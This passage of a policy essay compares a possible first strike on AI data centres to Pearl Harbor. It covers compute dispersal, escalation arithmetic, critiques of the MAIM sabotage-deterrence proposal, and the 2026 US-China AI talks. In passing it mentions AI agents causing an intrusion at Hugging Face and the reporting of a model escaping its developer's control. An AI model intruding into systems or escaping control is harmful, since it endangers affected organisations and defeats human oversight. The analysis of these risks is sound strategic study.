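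Developers are nevertheless building very large sites. Vogt and Kollars list an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, and they warn that such "megacampuses" concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few fixed places. The Texas site would draw roughly fifty times as much power as OpenAI's site in Abilene did at the end of 2025. Building on this scale makes commercial sense because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly, and do so fastest when they are close together. But developers can also spread the work across several data centres, as Google has done with its Gemini models since 2023.

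American compute as a whole is more dispersed than any one developer's, because many competing companies own it. A strike on one company's biggest site could set that company back severely while barely changing the country's position. An attacker worried about that developer might think the strike worthwhile, but one worried about American dominance would have to destroy far more compute.

Distance matters as much as the number of sites. Amazon's zones in the UAE were in separate buildings, which would have helped in a fire or a power cut, but they were within range of the same drones. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to prioritise geographic dispersion. The Pentagon seems to be moving towards dispersing its own computing. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes a planned military cloud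 contract that would avoid relying on a handful of fixed facilities.

Hardening a site helps less than spreading compute out. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground construction, anti-drone jamming and air defence, but finds them costly and possibly unreliable against a sustained swarm of cheap drones. An insurance executive whom Goldman interviewed thinks little can be done to protect data centres, which are effectively giant warehouses. The UAE is considering underground data centres anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Going underground would rule out a small, cheap raid, though it probably wouldn't stop a major power determined to destroy the site. Leaders may well decide not to attack if their only option is a large attack.

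Putting compute in another country can undo these gains. Under agreements announced in May 2025, American companies may build leading AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. An attacker could destroy American chips there without striking American soil, and might hope for a milder response than if it had attacked the United States itself. UNIDIR warns that a country at war may feel compelled to hit data centres in neutral states because its enemy's computing runs there. Dispersing compute abroad makes each site less important to its owner, but it could also spread a war to more countries.

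### What retaliation adds

The victim could begin its retaliation by destroying the attacker's compute. Suppose the follower has 20 units of compute and its rival has 80. A strike that destroys half the rival's compute cuts the rival's advantage from 4:1 to 2:1. If the rival then destroys half the follower's compute, the ratio returns to 4:1, and the follower has started a war without improving its relative position. Japan did not face this problem in 1941, because the United States could not sink Japan's fleet in port the following week. China and the United States could both retaliate against an attack on compute within hours.

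The exchange might escalate from attacks on compute to nuclear war. In the earlier example, the follower expected to gain 0.06 from a strike, on a scale where 1 means winning everything in dispute. If its losses from a nuclear war were 10 on the same scale, a 0.6 percent risk of that war would cancel the whole gain, even without counting other losses. Leaders who see domination as far worse than losing what is now in dispute would expect to gain 0.28, and the risk would have to be 2.8 percent to cancel that.

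No government can estimate the risk of nuclear war to within a percentage point or two, so its leaders could not know whether the risk was above or below the threshold. The example also overstates the benefit of a strike by assuming that success would halve the danger of domination, when the only direct benefit would be a delay.

The location of data centres could make escalation more likely. Balents notes that Northern Virginia has more than 300 of them, a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. American officers who saw missiles heading there would have minutes to guess whether the attacker was aiming at servers or at the government, and whether the warheads were nuclear. Cyberattacks and sabotage avoid this danger, which is partly why proposals such as MAIM start with them.

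A strike might also remove political obstacles to the programme it was meant to slow. Large data centres are unpopular in many American communities because of the electricity and water they use. Some counties have moratoriums on new ones, and lawmakers from both parties in several states are working on statewide bans, according to Brookings. This opposition could become very hard to sustain after a foreign attack on a data centre, as opposition to war did after Pearl Harbor. The government would probably treat AI as part of the war effort and use emergency powers to find land and electricity for it. Officials who wanted to go slowly for safety reasons would have a harder time being heard.

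Iraq reacted somewhat like this after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The strike gained Israel some time against the programme it could see, but Iraq then moved its nuclear weapons work to secret sites and put far more people and money into it. Inspectors uncovered this larger programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

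## Whether threats or reassurance prevent a first strike

In 1941 Japan's leaders believed Washington's threats and attacked anyway. This casts doubt on using threats to prevent an attack on data centres. MAIM, the best-known proposal for keeping the AI race stable, relies on threats.

### How two deterrents became targets

The Pacific Fleet was usually based on the American west coast. It sailed to Hawaii for exercises in the spring of 1940, and in May Roosevelt ordered it to stay. The fleet's commander, Admiral James Richardson, asked why. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, replied that the fleet's presence might deter Japan from moving into the Dutch East Indies. Richardson thought the fleet would impress Japan more if it went home and prepared properly. It was short of men and supply vessels, and he assumed the Japanese knew it. He made this case to Roosevelt in October 1940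 and lost his command the following February.

In the spring of 1941 the US Navy moved about a quarter of the Pacific Fleet to the Atlantic, including three battleships and a carrier. The remaining ships were too weak to stop a Japanese advance, but strong enough that Yamamoto would not leave them beside his route south. If they had been based on the west coast, more than 2,000 miles farther from Japan, his carriers would have found them very hard to reach.

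The American army made a similar mistake in the Philippines. For years its planners had doubted the army could hold the islands. In the summer of 1941 they decided that a new heavy bomber, the B-17, could defend the Philippines and threaten Japan itself. The first nine arrived in September. By early December there were 35, and the War Department planned to have well over a hundred by spring. On 15 November the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told a few journalists off the record that if war came, American bombers would set Japan's paper cities on fire. He wanted the warning to reach Japanese officials privately because he feared publicity would make Japan's army demand war at once.

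The 35 B-17 bombers in the Philippines were too few to stop an invasion, and the prospect of a hundred more gave Japan a reason to attack before they arrived. Japan's military staffs cited the growing garrison there as one of their main reasons not to wait until March. On 8 December, hours after the raid on Hawaii, Japanese aircraft caught about half of the B-17s on the ground near Manila.

A force that can hurt an enemy but cannot survive a surprise attack tempts that enemy to strike first. Nuclear powers later put missiles in submarines largely for this reason. A country would recreate the problem if its armed forces came to depend on AI running in a few large data centres.

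### An undelivered warning and an abandoned truce

In August 1941 Churchill urged Roosevelt to tell Japan that any further advance would bring American countermeasures, even if they led to war. The State Department softened the wording, and on 17 August Nomura, the Japanese ambassador, heard only that the United States would take whatever steps it thought necessary to protect its rights and security.

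In November Marshall and Stark worked out much more exact limits. They advised Roosevelt to fight if Japan attacked American, British or Dutch territory, or if its troops entered Thailand west of 100° East or south of 10° North. On 27 November they recommended warning Japan about the lines in Thailand. Nobody delivered the warning before Japan attacked.

A clearer warning probably would not have helped, because Japan's leaders already assumed America would fight. The threats lacked a believable promise that Japan would be safe if it held back. The economist Thomas Schelling later explained that an order to stop or be shot works only if the person who stops does not get shot. Even if Japan left the Indies alone, it would still get no oil, because Washington would end the asset freeze only if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina.

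Washington came closest to offering a way out with the three-month truce, or modus vivendi, that Hull drafted in late November. Roosevelt had sketched a six-month version in a note to Hull, under which Japan would get some oil and rice at once and more later. In return, Japan would send no more troops south or to the Manchurian border, and would stay out of any war between America and Germany. Hull's draft let Japan keep 25,000 troops in northern Indochina, on terms similar to those in Japan's Plan B. But it also let American aid to China continue, which Plan B was supposed to end.

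Hull dropped the truce partly because China and Britain objected, and news of a Japanese troop convoy may have been another reason. On the morning of 26 November, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told Roosevelt that a large convoy was heading south past Formosa. Stimson wrote in his diary that the president blew up and saw the convoy as proof of bad faith. Historians disagree about how much the news affected Hull's decision, since he may have made up his mind the night before. American codebreakers had also read a message from Tokyo giving Nomura until 29 November to reach a settlement.

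The truce would have done little to ease Nagano's fear, because it did not address what would happen to Japan once the new American fleet was ready. But the delay might have led some of Japan's leaders to reconsider going to war, because by February they would have known that Germany was not about to win. The Soviet army began its counter-offensive outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before the raid on Hawaii.

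### What MAIM proposes

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to deter attempts at AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and think it already describes the leading AI powers' situation, whether or not those powers realise it.

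They begin with what a country could do if it alone had superintelligence. It might achieve "subnuclear dominance", for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Or it might achieve a "strategic monopoly" by neutralising its rivals' nuclear weapons. The rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint, so they would treat the country's AI project as a threat to their survival. They would also be in danger if the country lost control of its AI.

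The remaining premise is that sabotage is fairly easy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. It adds that security at most developers is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

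A government would start with espionage. It could then covertly degrade a rival's training runs and, if that failed, damage the hardware with cyberattacks or bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want each government to tell the others in advance how it would escalate. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see what the centres contain. Hendrycks and Khoja add proposals for talks about red lines, checks on where chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They warn against hardening AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

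MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a government would have to act before its rival had harmed anyone, based on its judgement of how far the rival's AI had advanced. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They call MAIM "AI preemption", but by RAND's definitions it is mostly preventive.

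They compare it with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after they published that comparison, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The example therefore gives little reassurance that sabotage between nuclear-armed countries would not lead to war.

### Red lines that nobody can see

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objects that governments cannot observe a rival's AI progress well, and that a sudden advance could surprise them. A government that misjudges a rival's progress may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this uncertainty makes conflict more likely, but reply that it exists in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency measures would help.

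That reply is only partly convincing. Poor intelligence is dangerous in any race, but more so if governments have announced that they will attack when they see a certain sign.

The sign they propose is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs with no human involvement, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. The definition is clear enough, but people may hand over the work gradually, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell a developer whose staff still make decisions from one whose staff only approve decisions made by AI.

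David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most projections. They add that if Abecassis is right, governments could use inspections to enforce an earlier red line.

They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying where the threshold is, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Vagueness worked much less well in 1941. Japan assumed America would fight if it seized the colonies it wanted, so it attacked America as well. A government that cannot tell where a red line is may conclude that it has already crossed it.

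### Would the threat stop anyone?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM would work as well as nuclear deterrence, partly because retaliation is less reliable and victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need retaliation, and that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Those points are reasonable, but Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. A rival cannot reliably learn this from an anonymous attack, because it may blame the wrong country or mistake the sabotage for a software fault.

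Abecassis and the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr make a more damaging objection. A country that obeys the threat gives up its project, which is about as bad as losing it to sabotage, so the country may as well ignore the threat and try.

Suppose that giving up is worth 0 to a country and success is worth 1, and that a country that presses on has a probability m of losing its project to sabotage. If sabotage leaves it no worse off than giving up, pressing on is worth 1 − m, which is better than nothing unless sabotage is certain. The threat deters only if sabotage brings an additional loss, L, large enough that

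mL > 1 − m

With a 70 percent chance of sabotage, L must be more than 0.43, which means the victim must lose over two fifths of what it hoped to win, compared with stopping. Nuclear retaliation would easily do that. A ruined training run probably wouldn't, since the developer could restart from a saved copy. So the forms of sabotage least likely to start a war are also the least likely to deter a developer.

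Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if a country pressed on. It would have to spend money on protection, would have a reason to choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also doubt that any country would continue if it expected its rivals to keep escalating. That last point depends on the rivals being willing to actually attack, and the leader might doubt they would risk nuclear war to do so.

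### Whether sabotage would stay limited

The RAND researchers also worry about escalation, since a country with poor intelligence might attack too early. They call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country seeking total dominance is the coercive one, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to shift towards this view as governments come to understand the stakes, and argue that other countries could treat a bid for superintelligence as an act of war.

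They may be right about the ethics of some extreme case, but adopting their view as a rule for governments would give any frightened country a legal excuse to attack. The country leading the race would see the attack as plain aggression. Japan's declaration of war in 1941 also invoked self-defence.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This scenario is close to the Pearl Harbor comparison. They see it as a reason to keep projects open to sabotage, so that a frightened country has an option short of war.

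The IAPS analysis questions whether a country such as China would be frightened enough. For deterrence to work, China must also be willing to act on that fear, and the United States must back down when it does. Each step is plausible, but all of them together are less likely than any one. Wildeford and Delaney raise a related doubt, that governments may not have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and cyber units need little excuse to prepare, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert as American ones. Their reply supports the view that China has prepared options for sabotage, but Xi would still have to decide to use them.

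### Resilience, restraint and assurance

Mazarr favours a combination of restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on resilience and draws on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is for the country to avoid disaster and keep its options open, whoever reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

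The earlier model of a strike on compute shows what threats and reassurance could each do. In that example, untraceable sabotage was barely worthwhile, with an expected gain of 0.06 against a loss of 0.04. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Expected gain from a strike |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 |
| Resilience: the chance that a strike works falls from 50 to 25 percent | 0.03 |
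| Restraint and assurance: the follower's estimate of its chance of being dominated falls from 80 to 40 percent | 0.03 |
| Defences: the value of living under a dominant rival rises from 0.1 to 0.25 | 0.03 |

Any one of these changes would make sabotage a bad choice in the example. Although the numbers are invented, the example shows that a government can prevent an attack without completely removing a rival's fear.

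An advantage of resilience is that a country can begin it alone, for example by dispersing its compute and keeping spare transformers. But these steps do not reduce the fear of being overtaken, and could make it worse. If the leader protects its data centres so well that nobody can interfere with them, its rivals lose their last means of stopping it.

MAIM therefore requires AI projects to stay vulnerable so that the threat of sabotage is credible, whereas Rideout recommends making them robust so that they are less tempting targets. The better policy depends on what a follower would do if it could no longer sabotage its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that it would panic and escalate. The model suggests that, for most of the fears a government might plausibly have, it would be more likely to give up, because it could expect to lose far more from a missile attack than it would gain. Hendrycks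 and Khoja's fear looks more realistic for a government that saw domination as almost as bad as extinction.

Defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons work differently, by making it less terrible to come second. A country that is sure its nuclear missiles would survive an attack can tolerate a rival pulling ahead. The leader would benefit from its rival's confidence too, but Washington would have to see quieter Chinese submarines as good for American security, and few American politicians would say so in public.

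Restraint and assurance address the fear that could lead to a first strike. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about how a country in the lead could credibly promise not to dominate others. Because of the commitment problem, words alone would not be enough. The leader would have to do something now that required a sacrifice or was hard to undo. For example, it could refrain from building a missile defence that threatened its rival's deterrent, or let foreign inspectors confirm that it was not running an intelligence recursion. It could also share the gains, as Tan proposes.

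Each of these promises has a weak point. Inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is doing also learn where it is and how it works, which is useful to a saboteur. A later president can cancel an agreement. Software is easier to hide than a missile defence, so the follower would worry about what it had not inspected. And to make a promise strong enough to reassure its rival, the leader may have to give up much of the advantage it raced for.

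Roosevelt faced a milder version of this problem when he offered to have other powers guarantee Indochina's neutrality. The offer did not address Japan's fear of a much larger American navy, and Japan's ministries had already concluded that any concession would invite further demands. Reassurance works best before a government reaches that conclusion. China's leaders do not seem to have reached it yet, so Washington has reason to try reassurance now.

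### The talks of 2026

The AI talks that Trump and Xi agreed on in Beijing in May 2026 started slowly. In July, former American officials were still arguing for them on the grounds that Washington would gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, the two sides discussed AI on the margins of trade consultations (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). They also considered a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, but Lim and Kok (2026) thought mistrust could obstruct it (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

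Xi visited Washington later that month, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did set up a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which match closely except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing refers to AI. The American wording could itself cause trouble, because it makes ordinary software sound like the technology that strategists expect to decide who dominates the world.

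Before the November round, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, set out what Beijing wanted to discuss: a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents such as a model escaping its developer's control, and a place for AI in wider international talks (*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). It called for the two sides to settle which events a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds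 Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that used AI, and not to let AI launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue as planned, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

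If AI agents caused another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, this time in China, a quick and truthful message through the channel might stop Beijing from treating it as the act of a government. The pledge on human control also makes an attack that nobody ordered a little less likely. Neither would do much to stop a government that chose to strike because it feared being overtaken, since that fear may not rest on a misunderstanding.

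In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules three days before the leaders met. Bessent also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own. If so, the licensed sales give Beijing less of a stake in the current arrangement than they could.

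Hull and Nomura met dozens of times in 1941, and each government knew roughly what the other wanted. The talks failed because neither government would offer terms the other could accept. The American and Chinese talks have at least started while neither side has a deadline for war. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. So far the talks have covered accidents and military decisions, but have produced no announced limit on how far either country may pull ahead or what it may do with its lead.
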